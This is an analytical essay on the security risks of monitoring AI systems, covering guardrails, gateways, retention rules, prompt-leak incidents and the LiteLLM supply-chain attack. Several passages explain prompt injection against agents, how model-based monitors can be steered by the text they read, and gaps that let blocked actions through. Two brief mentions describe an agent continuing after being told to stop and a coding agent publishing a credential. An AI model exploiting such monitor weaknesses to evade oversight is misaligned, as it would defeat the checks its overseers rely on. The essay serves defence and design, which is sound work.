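# When Monitoring an AI System Adds Risk: The Oversight Layer as a Target and a Point of Failure

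## What an oversight layer does and what access it needs

Companies that deploy AI systems usually use other software to catch misuse and mistakes. One program scans what users type and another scans what the model writes back. If the system is an agent, a model that can act through tools such as a command line, another program decides whether a proposed action may go ahead. The oversight layer consists of these checks, the logs they write and the people who read the logs. A monitor is any program, model or person in this layer that examines inputs, outputs or actions for signs of harm.

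A monitor has to read a prompt to judge it, and the prompt may contain source code, customer records or a password that someone pasted in by accident. To stop an action, the monitor has to receive it before it is carried out. Both kinds of access can cause harm if the monitor breaks or an attacker takes control of it. Whether adding a monitor makes a system less safe depends on what the monitor can access and how it can fail, which is easiest to see by following one request through a typical setup.

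### One request, from the agent to the reviewer

Suppose a developer asks their company's coding agent to read a bug report and fix the bug. The agent combines the developer's request, its standing instructions and some source files into a prompt, which it sends to the company's gateway. A gateway is a service that forwards requests from applications to AI models and can log, filter or change them. It checks the agent's company-issued key, replaces it with the key to the company's account with the model provider, and forwards the prompt to the model.

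Before the prompt reaches the model, it passes through an input guardrail. A guardrail is an automatic check that can block or alter a request, a response or an action. Many companies get theirs from a moderation service, often run by another firm, which judges content against a policy. Microsoft runs both prompts and completions on its AI platform through classification models that check for categories of harmful content. The model then responds. An agent's response is often a request to use a tool ("open the bug report", "run this command"). An output guardrail checks the text of the response.

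The action check comes next. It is separate because it examines the command itself, whereas Llama Guard, a widely used family of moderation models, classifies text. *AgentTrust* (2026), which describes a checker for agents' tool calls, notes that Llama Guard's verdict on a command that erases an entire file system will depend on the surrounding words, not on the fact that the command can't be undone. If the action check approves, the command runs and the result goes back to the agent, which builds a new prompt and starts again, perhaps dozens of times for one bug. Each pass leaves a copy in a log store, commonly kept for 30 days. A human reviewer reads the few exchanges that the automatic checks have flagged.

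The table shows the access each component has in an arrangement like this. Products differ, and a careful company can remove some of this access.

| Component | Can read | Secrets it holds | Can change or stop | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Every prompt and response of every application behind it | Keys to accounts with model providers | Any request or response, and the choice of model | Every application behind it loses its models |
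| Input guardrail | The whole prompt, including attached files | Usually a key to a moderation service | The prompt | Requests stop, or pass unexamined |
| Output guardrail | The answer, and often the conversation before it | Usually a key to a moderation service | The answer | Answers stop, or pass unexamined |
| Action check | The proposed command, and in some designs the files and network traffic it touches | Sometimes a certificate that lets it decrypt traffic | The action | The agent stops work, or acts unchecked |
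| Log store | Copies of whatever the other components send | Any password or key that appeared in a prompt | Nothing in live traffic | Evidence goes missing while work carries on |
| Human reviewer | Flagged exchanges and their context | A login to the logs and review tools | An account, an agent, or an action awaiting approval | Alerts pile up unread, or approvals wait |

Showing each monitor as little as possible tends to make it less effective, though it might shrink the second column. Matsuzaki, in *Securing AI agents*, ran the same attack against two agents for Datadog, a company that sells monitoring software. In both cases the user innocently asked for a summary of a bug report that contained a planted instruction (an indirect prompt injection) to fetch a dummy secret and include it in the reply. On Amazon's managed agent service, the customer's guardrail could run only at the tool,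 where it received the details of the current call but none of the conversation. It recognised the secret in the tool's output, but it could not check whether the call fit the user's request. On the second agent, which Datadog had built itself, the company's product ran at four points in the loop with the full conversation at each. It flagged the planted text, then the call for the secret, then the final answer.

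This is one attack, staged by the seller of the better-performing product, so it doesn't show how often either arrangement works. But the mechanism is general, because a request to read a secret may be routine or may be theft, and telling them apart requires contextual data that a company would rather not copy to another service.

### Where a check sits, how it breaks and how often it errs

Inline oversight must approve traffic before it passes. Microsoft's filter works this way. Varshney (2026), a moderator on the company's support forum, told a customer whose safe requests kept failing that the filter checks every request before the model responds. Inline checks add delay even when nothing is wrong. In Matsuzaki's test, each check took between 1.5 and 2.2 seconds, and the six checks needed for one short task added more than ten seconds. Out-of-band oversight examines a copy of the traffic,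 so it causes no delay, but it can only raise an alarm about the first harmful action, not prevent it.

Developers who add an inline monitor must also decide whether the system stops when the monitor breaks (failing closed) or continues unmonitored (failing open). This choice can be easy to overlook because it may take only a few lines of code. In Matsuzaki's sample function, if the call to the guardrail returns an error, the block setting withholds the content, so it fails closed, while the detect-only setting passes the content along. But if nobody has filled in the guardrail's identifier, the function returns the text unchecked in either setting, so a team could believe it has a fail-closed check when it has none.

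Two rates measure how accurately a working monitor judges cases. The detection rate is the share of harmful cases that it flags; the rest are misses. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it wrongly flags. Most monitors have a threshold, such as Datadog's sensitivity setting from 0 to 1, and setting it to catch more harmful cases also means flagging more harmless ones. Because harmful cases are rare, even a low false positive rate can overwhelm reviewers with false alarms. If 10 of 100,000 actions are harmful, a monitor with a detection rate of 90 percent and a false positive rate of 2 percent would catch nine of the ten and raise about 2,000 false alarms, so about one alert in 223 would be a real case.

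### The reference monitor

Computer security has had a standard for this kind of component since 1972. The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and the only thing keeping them apart was an operating system that a hostile user could attack by writing programs for it. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, proposed a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, another program or a device against what that program's user may do. Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism that does the checking:

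- It must be tamper-proof, because nobody can vouch for a check that an attacker can alter.
- It must always be invoked, for every program, the operating system included.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test it completely, which Anderson equated with being able to prove it correct.

The last requirement came from experience with the operating systems of the time, which ran to 100,000 instructions or more. Anderson thought it virtually impossible to validate a program of that size.

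A monitor built on a large language model fails the size requirement. Its behaviour depends on billions of learned parameters, and no one can prove what it will do with the next input. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) likewise concludes that such monitors are probabilistic, open to prompt injection and unable to give formal guarantees.

A model-based monitor is also vulnerable to tampering, in a form that Anderson had no need to consider. Even if a company secures the model's code and weights, an attacker can sway its verdict through the text it reads. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-0 by Default*, ran thirteen experiments on the coding agents Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, and found that a model-based permission monitor received text controlled by the agent it was judging. A wrong verdict on misleading input may be an error rather than tampering, but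 the result for the company is the same, since the attacker has influenced the check without breaking into anything.

A language model used as a monitor can in principle always be invoked if engineers put it in the right place, but in practice there are gaps. Li and colleagues found access checks inside individual tools, so a file write that one tool refused could still go through another. Microsoft's content filter does not cover audio models such as Whisper.

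A monitor that uses simple rules instead of a language model can still be bypassed or tampered with. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) describes a rule-based monitor that makes decisions without any models. It acknowledges that the monitor is only partly tamper-proof, and that the only part small enough to verify is a text matcher that an adversary can evade. A check small enough to prove correct usually accounts for too little of what an agent is doing.

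### Kairos and the division of labour

*KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) tries to get around this by giving the two jobs to different parts. It runs the agent inside a small virtual machine, which can reach the working files and the network only through a monitor on the host computer. The same file operations and network requests reach the monitor whether the agent uses a tool or writes its own script. The operator writes a short policy that lists the trusted sources, the sensitive data and the destinations that may receive that data. The monitor releases what the policy permits, refuses what a rule forbids and defers the rest.

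Deferral is the new part. The monitor writes a deferred file change to a copy that only the agent can see, or holds back a deferred request while the agent continues with a stand-in reply. Suppose a web page persuades the agent to install a script that runs at every code commit. Many projects use such scripts, so forbidding them all would be impractical, but the policy can't establish that this one is safe. The monitor defers the change and the agent continues working. At the next commit, the script tries to send out a private key. The policy refuses that, which gives a separate decision-maker, by default a language model, the evidence to discard the script. Because this model reads untrusted text, an attacker may fool it, so Hempel and colleagues limit its authority. It can release only what the policy has deferred, it can never overturn a refusal, and a failed call to it counts as a refusal.

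On AgentDojo, a standard set of prompt-injection tests, Kairos cut the share of successful attacks from 47.0 to 2.7 percent, and the agent completed 85.1 percent of its ordinary tasks, against 82.7 percent without any defence. A strict version that refused everything the policy did not approve was about as secure, but the agent completed only 42.7 percent of its tasks. So on these tests the security came from the simple policy, and adding the language model let the agent complete more tasks. When an attacker rewrote each injection over six rounds, 8.8 percent of attacks succeeded, compared with 52.4 percent on an undefended agent. The tests used simulated tools, so they tested Kairos's decisions but not the virtual machine's boundary. The main agent was GPT-4.1, a model from 2025.

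Kairos makes a good case that its monitor meets Anderson's "always invoked" requirement. Hempel and colleagues assume the other two requirements by treating the host, the isolation software and the monitor as trustworthy and correct, and they leave availability out of their threat model. Complete coverage also requires broad access. The monitor's proxy decrypts the agent's network traffic, including everything the agent sends to its model provider, which the proxy logs and forwards, so whoever controls the proxy can read all of that traffic.

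Tether, which Sistla and colleagues built mainly at Google, goes further on proof. It runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system, works out what the command did, and keeps the changes only if a policy allows them. The policy is written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, so policy writers can prove, for example, that no network access happens after a sensitive file is read. Tether stopped every attack whose effects it could trace, with false positive rates of 2.3 and 5.0 percent on two benchmarks. The proofs cover the policy, but Sistla and colleagues take other components on trust, including the network proxy, the step that infers what a command did, and the host's operating-system kernel, which is far larger than the systems that Anderson had given up on validating.

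### Why a shared gateway is a hard thing to secure

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) lists eight design principles, two of which bear on gateways. Economy of mechanism means keeping a design as simple and small as possible. Saltzer and Schroeder reason that ordinary use will not reveal a mistake that opens an unwanted path, because ordinary users do not try improper paths. Someone has to find the mistake by inspecting the system line by line, which is practical only if the system is small. Least common mechanism means minimising the machinery that many users share and all depend on. Shared machinery can leak information from one user to another, and it has to satisfy every user, which is harder than satisfying one.

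Companies install a shared gateway to have many functions in one place. The open-source LiteLLM, for example, translates between the formats of different model providers, and gateways commonly also store keys, track spending, retry failed requests, run guardrails and write logs. Each function adds code, much of it from outside libraries, to a process that holds the company's keys. The legal department's prompts and the coding agent's prompts go through that same process, so a bug can expose either to the other and a crash stops both. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended giving each user a separate copy of the function where possible. For gateways, that would mean one per department, each with its own limited keys, and more work for whoever runs them.

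Another of their principles, complete mediation, is in tension with this one. It requires a check on every access to every object, and the easiest way to do this is to send all traffic through one point. I do not think the two can be cleanly reconciled.

Saltzer and Schroeder offered their principles as warnings, not absolute rules. A design that breaks one deserves careful review and may pass it. A gateway is more likely to pass if it does little besides forwarding and its keys grant limited access.

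They also explained why some failures stay hidden. When a mechanism grants permission case by case, a mistake usually makes it refuse something legitimate, and somebody complains. A mechanism that looks for things to exclude, as most guardrails do, fails by letting something through, and normal use may never reveal the mistake.

Oversight can add risk to a system in six ways:

- The prompts and logs that monitors collect give thieves, courts and careless insiders a store of sensitive data that would not otherwise exist.
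- Attackers can compromise the monitor's own software or steal the credentials it holds, and so reach everything behind it.
- Someone who controls what a monitor reads can steer its verdicts, and so turn its power to block, alter or approve against the people it protects.
- An inline monitor that breaks or slows down can take working systems down with it.
- People who believe that a monitor is watching may take more risks or drop other precautions, even when it misses much of what matters.
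- Several monitors that share a model, a supplier or a blind spot can all fail on the same case, while the company counts them as separate layers of defence.

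## Stored prompts and logs as a target

A guardrail that judges one exchange at a time can discard each exchange afterwards, but it misses some misuse because no single exchange looks wrong. In Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gives the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software, then in a later conversation asks about remote access or what security tools can detect. A system administrator might ask any of these questions, but when they come from the same user, they could also be preparation for a break-in.

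OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes other patterns of this kind. Attackers may probe a model's safeguards repeatedly, coordinate across several accounts or present an attack as routine research. An agent can also go wrong during a long task, for example by continuing after its user tells it to stop.

A monitor can connect two requests only if it has some record of the earlier one when the later one arrives. The retention window is how long a provider keeps prompts and responses for review. With a 30-day window, a monitor can compare today's request with anything the same customer sent in the past month.

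A provider could keep a risk score for each request and delete the text, which would leave a thief with little worth stealing. But each question in Houze's example would probably get a low score, and adding up low scores would mostly pick out customers who use the model a lot. Keeping the text also lets investigators who learn of a new attack technique search the past month's requests for it, whereas an old score reflects only what the monitor was set up to detect that day. These are good reasons to keep the text, although they don't establish how many attacks it helps catch.

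### Measuring the exposure

The simplest measure of what a store puts at risk is the number of prompts received per day multiplied by the number of days they are kept. A provider that receives 1 million prompts a day and keeps them for 30 days stores 30 million prompts at any time.

The risk also depends on the number of copies, because logs end up in backups, analysis systems and other companies' products. If three copies each have, say, an independent 2 percent chance of a breach in a given year, the chance of at least one breach is 1 − 0.98³, or 5.9 percent. Real copies are rarely independent, and the figure falls towards 2 percent if they tend to be breached together, as when credentials stolen from a gateway open all three.

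This measure applies to a thief who copies the store once and leaves. A thief who stays also collects each new day's prompts, so the total is the daily volume times the sum of the retention window and the days spent inside. At 1 million prompts a day, a thief who stays 60 days gets 90 million prompts if the provider keeps them for 30 days, and 60 million if it keeps nothing. Keeping nothing protects only the prompts sent before the thief got in.

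The count also doesn't reflect what the prompts contain. One exposed prompt with the password to a company's main database could do more damage than a million exposed requests to tidy up an email.

Customers often create further copies themselves. Anthropic's Compliance API gives companies on its Enterprise plan access to their employees' conversations with Claude, so that outside security products can search them for leaked data or breaches of company policy, which is a form of oversight by the employer. Any product that stores the conversations it fetches holds another copy with its own retention window and logins, and Anthropic's deletion schedule does not apply to that copy. If a security archive kept the same million prompts a day for a year, it would hold 365 million. If the customer then persuaded the AI provider to cut its retention window from 30 days to zero, the total stored across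 both would fall by less than 8 percent.

### Anthropic's 30-day rule and OpenAI's alternative

Many businesses prefer that their AI provider keep none of their data. Zero data retention (ZDR) is a provider's commitment not to keep prompts or responses after processing a request. OpenAI and Anthropic have offered it to eligible customers.

Anthropic stopped offering zero data retention as standard for its most capable models. Its stated reason is that some misuse is detectable only across many requests. Anthropic keeps prompts and responses for these models for at least 30 days, then deletes them automatically unless they are part of a safety investigation or the law requires it to keep them. Automated systems examine the stored data for harmful content. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists the models subject to this rule. The first were Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, designated on June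 9, 2026, and Anthropic added their successors in August and November. The rule also applies when customers use the models through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud.

In an August risk report that Axios quotes, Anthropic predicted that the rule would be unpopular and would pose real risks to its business, especially if competitors did not follow. It still called retention essential for detecting sophisticated attacks that span several requests.

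A hospital or bank may have promised its clients that nobody else will keep their records. OpenAI wrote that retention requirements conflict with many organisations' security obligations or their commitments to the people they serve. OpenAI had a reason to stress this conflict because it was competing for those customers, but Anthropic also acknowledges that privacy or regulatory obligations make it difficult for some organisations to let Anthropic hold the data.

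On August 19 OpenAI previewed an alternative called Private Safety Processing. Automated systems look for patterns across related interactions, while the content stays on infrastructure that the customer controls. OpenAI was also developing a version in which it stores the content, encrypted with keys that the customer controls and OpenAI staff don't have. When the system finds a risk, OpenAI receives the category and severity of the alert, and the customer receives the full alert. OpenAI staff do not see the content unless the customer shares it, for instance to appeal a decision. The exception is images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material, which OpenAI keeps for manual review and reporting, even for customers with ZDR.

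Anthropic followed with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which combines automated monitoring with the option to keep the monitoring data in cloud infrastructure that the customer controls. The table compares the three arrangements, based on Anthropic's *Covered Models* and OpenAI's August description of its system. "Unspecified" means that neither document settles the point.

| | Anthropic's 30-day rule | Private Safety Processing | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
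|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the prompts | Anthropic | The customer, or OpenAI in encrypted form | The customer, if it chooses |
| Who holds the keys | Unspecified | The customer | Unspecified |
| Where the analysis runs | Anthropic's automated systems | Unspecified | Unspecified |
| Who sees an alert | Anthropic | The customer in full; OpenAI sees category and severity | Unspecified |
| Other points left open | When staff may read stored prompts | How a customer can verify what the software sends out | How long the customer must keep the data, and whether Anthropic can read it |

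OpenAI was testing its system with early customers in August and planned to start the rollout and publish a technical white paper in September. Anthropic is introducing its system in phases from autumn 2026. In the meantime, it is temporarily letting eligible customers use ZDR with the Fable models for their own internal business applications. Its real-time classifiers still check that traffic, but Anthropic does not have the stored data it called essential. Presumably Anthropic considers vetted companies using a model internally less likely to be the source of a sophisticated attack, and it can withdraw the arrangement if they misuse it.

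### What changes when the customer holds the data

Having customers store their own prompts splits one large target into many smaller ones. Suppose 100 customers each keep 300,000 prompts, instead of one provider keeping all 30 million, and every store has the same independent 2 percent yearly chance of a breach that exposes all its prompts. The average loss is 600,000 prompts a year either way. Splitting the storage raises the yearly chance of at least one breach from 2 percent to 87 percent, but makes losing all 30 million prompts practically impossible. If the customers protect their stores less well than the provider would have, the average loss goes up. A large bank might well protect its prompts better than an AI company would, but a 20-person firm probably wouldn't.

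The model must read a prompt to answer it, wherever the prompt is stored. A monitor also needs readable text, so encrypted prompts have to be decrypted somewhere for analysis, and whoever controls that machine might be able to read them. The location of the analysis therefore matters as much as the location of the data, and a customer would want OpenAI's white paper to specify where the analysis runs.

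NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) describes a break-in of this kind. NEAR AI runs models for customers and offers a confidential mode that uses protected hardware. On November 8 an intruder exploited a flaw in the software that runs the models and gained control of one server. NEAR AI says the intruder could have observed requests, including those in confidential mode, while the server was processing them. Because the exposure did not involve an oversight store, a different storage arrangement would not have helped.

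The new designs also leave much of the investigation to the customer. Harmful cases are rare, so most alerts are likely to be false, and someone has to read the conversation to check. Anthropic has the text it needs to do this under its rule, but under OpenAI's design the customer has to investigate and then decide whether to share the conversation to clear its name. This may work well when the culprit is one employee and the employer wants to know. When the customer itself is misusing the model, it learns that OpenAI has flagged it. Because the customer also controls the evidence, Anderson's requirement that a monitor be tamper-proof is harder to meet. OpenAI can still act on the category and severity of the alert, but without having read what the customer wrote.

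### What Dragos found by planting fake credentials

These arrangements all depend on companies keeping their promises about data, which customers normally cannot check. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) reports an experiment by the industrial security company Dragos that tested such promises.

Between July and November 2026, Dragos sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services. Each contained web links and login credentials, known as canaries, that appeared nowhere else. KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* explains that the credentials included working keys to empty accounts on Amazon's cloud, where Dragos could record every login. If anyone used a key, they or their software must have read the one prompt that contained it. Dragos could then identify that request's model, route and privacy setting.

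The canaries revealed thefts at three inference providers, companies that run AI models for others. None knew until Dragos told them. The earliest theft began in mid-July. The largest was at a provider to which Dragos had sent a couple of hundred keys, each in a single request, during a few short periods in late October. The attacker took every request sent in those periods. The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) reports that the thief tried some keys within hours and made tens of thousands of calls to Amazon's systems, looking for stored files, passwords and ways to keep access. Real customers' requests passed through alongside the canaries, and Dragos thinks the attackers almost certainly copied those too.

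Some of the stolen keys came from requests that the provider had rejected before any model ran. Dragos infers that the attacker was copying requests as they arrived rather than taking them from storage. If so, a promise not to store requests could not have protected them. In the other two thefts, the attackers took some requests marked ZDR. This doesn't prove that those providers broke their promise, since a thief copying live traffic would also get these requests.

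Other prompts leaked without a break-in. On a marketplace where sellers compete to run models at the lowest price, some sellers had switched on request logging and were reading what came through. One of them, working from a home connection in France, took passwords from two prompts and manually tried to log in with them. One key this person tested had reached the marketplace through a router that forwarded some of its traffic there without telling customers. Dragos traced about 2,000 routes, and several hundred included a system it could not identify.

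Dragos also found evidence that a provider ignored privacy settings. An unnamed Chinese AI lab's systems opened the links in more than half of the prompts sent to its models, including about two-thirds of the requests marked ZDR or "no data collection". A system can open a link immediately without keeping the prompt, but one link appeared in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app, 24 days after Dragos had sent it. Within two minutes, people in Beijing and Shanghai had opened it on three desktop computers and three phones. Dragos had given the provider only the first eight characters of the link, so whoever posted it must have found the rest in something stored by the lab or someone else along the route.

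These results don't show how often providers lose prompts. Dragos has not named the three breached providers or said how many services the two million prompts were spread over, so three breaches might be a large share or a small one. The method also misses anyone who copies prompts without using a key or opening a link, so the true number of leaks could be higher. For most of the thefts, it can't show whether the thief found the prompt in a store or in transit, or why any store existed. Dragos sells security products, which gives it a reason to report leaks, but a login to an otherwise unused account is hard to explain unless a prompt leaked.

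OpenRouter, a gateway that passes requests to many inference providers, responded on November 22. According to its *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026), it removed three providers and notified all customers who might have been affected. It also withdrew the ZDR label from 125 endpoints (an endpoint is one provider's access point for one model), some as a precaution. Customers who selected ZDR endpoints had been relying on labels that did not reliably match what providers did. The findings showed no breach of OpenRouter itself. OpenRouter has not named the three providers, and KBY Technologies points out that neither company has said whether they are the same three that Dragos found. OpenRouter is now adapting the canary method to test providers continuously and is checking whether they forward requests to anyone else.

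### MiniMax's security monitor

In one case the oversight layer itself made the copies. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) summarises a notice that the Chinese AI company MiniMax published on November 24. According to the notice, MiniMax's security monitoring system had extracted links from some requests forwarded to the company, stored them in security logs and automatically opened some of them. This included links from requests marked ZDR. The News International's *MiniMax data exposure warning* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that Dragos identified MiniMax as the company that exposed data from users who had opted out of retention. MiniMax is therefore probably the unnamed Chinese lab in the study.

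Security software often opens links to check whether they are malicious, and this may have been the purpose here. But many private documents are protected only by a link that nobody could guess, so anyone who can read a log of those links can also read the documents.

MiniMax says it recorded only links and internet addresses, and found no sign in the requests it checked that prompts or responses had reached third parties. Dragos thought the person who posted the link on Feishu had read a stored copy of the whole prompt. A log of complete links would explain the post equally well. In that case, the people most likely to have read the link would be those with access to the monitor's logs, and a statement about third parties would not cover MiniMax's own staff.

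Some affected customers might not have known that MiniMax would receive their requests. In Dragos's study, prompts sent to American hosting companies that resell the unnamed lab's models set off the same link-opening system. One provider, Novita, has confirmed forwarding some requests for MiniMax models to MiniMax itself (Faisal, 2026, *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts*). Someone could therefore choose a provider for its privacy policy and still have their prompt examined by the monitor of a company they had no agreement with. MiniMax has deleted the stored links and switched off the mechanism on the forwarding routes that it has confirmed. Atlas Cloud, which resells MiniMax's models, told customers to treat any secret they had sent to three of those models as exposed.

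### Prompts kept for other purposes

The other large leaks of autumn 2026 involved data that companies had kept for ordinary business reasons. They show what can happen to stored prompts, whatever the reason for storing them, but they should not count as failures of monitoring.

Faisal reports a November 21 account from Together AI, another inference provider. The company had collected samples of customers' prompts, mainly from four days in June and July, to test its software, and kept them in a private online repository. One of its AI coding agents then published a credential for that repository in the company's public code. An automated scan found the credential and the company removed it, but somebody had already downloaded the samples. The intruder searched them for more credentials and tested the ones they found, including five of Dragos's canaries.

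Together AI has since made ZDR the default for new accounts. It also now checks proposed code changes for credentials before accepting them, because the earlier scan, like any out-of-band check, could only report a mistake after it had happened. Four days of samples is a small store by the measure above, but the intruder still found something in it worth testing.

Fireworks AI, which runs models for more than 10,000 customers, had two breaches in October. The company said attackers reached its development machines through a cloud provider that hosted them (Greig, 2026, *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*). The affected customers included Notion, which makes software for notes and documents. Notion reported that the stolen data included transcripts of chats with its AI assistant and that the incident affected fewer than 1 percent of its workspaces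 (*Fireworks AI incident*, 2026).

Notion used the transcripts for its Insights feature, which shows customers how their staff use AI. Insights is analytics, not safety monitoring, but the data flow was much like that of a moderation service, with one company storing conversations and sending them to another for classification. KIberblick's *Notion-AI-Chats beim Fireworks-Angriff erbeutet* (2026) quotes Notion as saying that Fireworks had promised by contract to keep no data, and that Notion learned during its investigation that Fireworks had kept some. Fireworks maintains that its inference service keeps no data by default and was not affected. Notion deleted its data from Fireworks's systems on November 4, two days before Fireworks warned that the attackers might have taken customer data.

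For most of the affected workspaces, the transcripts did not identify their authors or workspaces. This limits the harm unless the conversation itself contains a name or a password. A monitor that looks for misuse across many requests could not use such transcripts, because it needs to link requests from the same customer. Replacing names with codes would still leave the conversations linked, and a month of one person's conversations is usually enough to identify them. So a store kept for safety monitoring would probably reveal more than the one that Notion lost.

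The exposure at 302.ai, an AI platform, was much larger. In *302.ai Data Leak Exposes Private Chats and 17.6M Files*, Abdullahi (2026) reported in October that the 17.6 million files included private chats and business documents. A provider that stored a million prompts a day would have more items than that after 18 days. But the number of files alone doesn't show that the leak was connected to oversight.

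None of these cases involves the theft of a provider's safety-monitoring archive. The argument that such archives are dangerous rests on their similarity to the stores that did leak, and on the one monitor that copied links it should not have copied. The similarity is close enough to take seriously because thieves search for credentials, and both kinds of store contain them.

Companies that keep prompts for monitoring can use Dragos's method on themselves by placing fake credentials in their own log stores. No legitimate program has reason to use these credentials, so the companies can treat any attempt to log in with them as a sign of a break-in. The three providers where Dragos detected thefts might have found them on their own this way. The method would cost little and would not require another copy of anyone's data, but it would not detect a thief who took business plans and never tried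 the credentials.

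## Attacks through the monitor's software and credentials

An attacker who copies a log store gets old prompts and any passwords people left in them. Taking over the gateway or scanner also lets the attacker use its access. A scanner has to open the files it checks. A gateway may hold cloud permissions and connections to a company's internal systems as well as its model keys, according to eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* (2026).

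Companies also tend to trust security tools more than other software. They let scanners update automatically because a scanner that doesn't know about recent flaws is of little use. A malicious update can therefore be installed without anyone approving it. If the scanner then opens a file full of passwords, that looks like normal scanning.

In a supply-chain compromise, an attacker reaches victims through software or a service they already trust. The attacker breaks into one supplier, and the supplier's customers install the malicious code themselves. An attack on a popular gateway can reach many customers. Xygeni's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* puts downloads of the open-source gateway LiteLLM at about 3.6 million a day.

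### Trivy, LiteLLM and the European Commission

Trivy is a vulnerability scanner from Aqua Security that developers use to check their software for known flaws before release. It examines code rather than AI behaviour, so it isn't strictly part of an oversight layer. But in March 2026, a group called TeamPCP used it to reach a gateway that is part of one.

Many companies run Trivy on their build servers, the machines that automatically test, package and publish new versions of their software. These servers often hold valuable credentials, such as those needed to publish the software. The malicious code that TeamPCP got into Trivy collected the credentials it found and sent them out.

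LiteLLM's developers ran Trivy on their build servers, and LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says they believe the attack on them started with Trivy. On March 24 the attackers bypassed the official release process and uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM to PyPI, the public index from which most Python programmers install software. These versions installed a program that searched the user's machine for cloud keys, database passwords and other secrets, and sent them to a web address made to look like LiteLLM's. PyPI blocked both versions after about 40 minutes. LiteLLM was cautious about the cause because the investigation was still open, but *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (Hartman, 2026) reports that Datadog's researchers also traced the attack back to Trivy.

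The European Commission was breached through a compromised version of Trivy, not through LiteLLM. CERT-EU (2026), the cybersecurity service of the EU institutions, found that the Commission had received this version through its normal software updates. The attackers used it to obtain a key to the Commission's Amazon cloud. They used the key the same day to look for more secrets, and they attached a new access key to an existing user to make their activity harder to spot.

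The attackers copied about 340 GB of data (91.7 GB compressed) from the service that hosts the Commission's public websites. The data belonged to as many as 71 clients of that service, 42 of them inside the Commission and at least 29 in other EU bodies. It included names, email addresses and about 52,000 files of outgoing email, mostly automatic notifications with little content. CERT-EU found no sign that the attackers altered a website or moved into the Commission's other cloud accounts, although the stolen key might have let them.

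| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| March 19 | The compromised Trivy gives attackers a key to the Commission's cloud, and they start using it |
| March 24 | Attackers publish two malicious versions of LiteLLM at 10:39 UTC, and PyPI blocks them about 40 minutes later |
| March 24 | The Commission's security centre receives its first alerts |
| March 25 | The Commission informs CERT-EU and shuts off the stolen key |
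| March 28 | ShinyHunters, an extortion group, publishes the Commission's data |
| March 30 | LiteLLM releases a clean version from a rebuilt release process |

Australian police have since charged two men they allege are members of TeamPCP, according to Martin (2026) in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*.

Both thefts were possible because a scanner could reach credentials it did not need. A scanner has to read code but does not need permission to publish it. The remedy is to run the scanner on a machine with no publishing credential, and to publish from a separate machine that runs as little outside software as possible. LiteLLM's rebuilt process isolates its environments in this way. CERT-EU advises companies to check whether their build servers can reach cloud keys, and to limit any such key to the permissions it needs. A key that could only read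 the files to be scanned would have been much less useful to a thief than the one Trivy could reach, which had management rights over other Commission accounts. CERT-EU's report does not explain why Trivy had access to that key.

### The alert five days later

The Commission's own monitoring found the breach. On March 24 its security centre received alerts about unusual use of Amazon's interfaces, a possible account compromise and an abnormal rise in network traffic. The attackers had got in through Trivy, another security tool, but the monitoring could still catch them because it watched how people used the cloud accounts, which the malicious code in Trivy did not control.

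The intruder had a working key for five days, which is a long time. The rise in traffic may well have been the data leaving, in which case the alert came too late to prevent the theft. But the alert did let the Commission shut off the key the next day, and as far as CERT-EU can tell, no one had moved into the Commission's other accounts by then.

CERT-EU recommends that organisations keep scanning for vulnerabilities and also monitor their build servers for unexpected access to secrets or connections to unknown addresses. This seems right, since a company that dropped its scanner would miss the flaws it would have found. But each added tool brings in another supplier that someone could break into. Xygeni reports that TeamPCP poisoned a second scanner, Checkmarx's KICS, in the same campaign.

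The malicious LiteLLM releases lasted 40 minutes rather than five days partly because of luck. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (Crosley, 2026) attributes their discovery to a programming mistake by the attacker.

### How many victims LiteLLM had

Published estimates of the damage differ by a factor of hundreds. Crosley gives 47,000 installations. G DATA's *LiteLLM in the crosshairs* (2026) says hundreds of thousands of systems may have downloaded the malicious versions. Hartman's summary from early April says the security company Mandiant knew of more than 1,000 affected "SaaS environments" (companies' online software services), and also cites an estimate of 500,000 machines.

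Much of the gap comes from counting different things. Mandiant's figure and the figure of 500,000 machines cover TeamPCP's whole campaign, including Trivy, while Crosley's covers LiteLLM alone. A company with thousands of machines might count once in Mandiant's tally. Counting installations can also overstate the number of victims, because a build server may install the same package dozens of times a day on temporary machines, some of which hold no secrets.

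Xygeni's figure of 3.6 million LiteLLM downloads a day, if spread evenly, works out to about 100,000 in 40 minutes, including downloads of older versions. So 47,000 malicious installations is plausible, but hundreds of thousands is hard to believe unless G DATA's number covers more than LiteLLM.

These figures don't measure the harm. Sportradar, a Swiss sports-data company that attackers reached through Trivy, counts as one victim, but Hartman reports that its breach exposed 328 pairs of platform keys and a list of 161 client organisations. Each key could open another company's systems.

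The attack did not affect people who used LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-made package that contains the program and the other software it needs. LiteLLM builds the image with pinned versions, meaning it specifies the exact version of each component instead of using the newest. The image therefore never included the malicious versions, which were the newest for 40 minutes. Customers of LiteLLM's cloud service and people who installed LiteLLM from source code were also safe.

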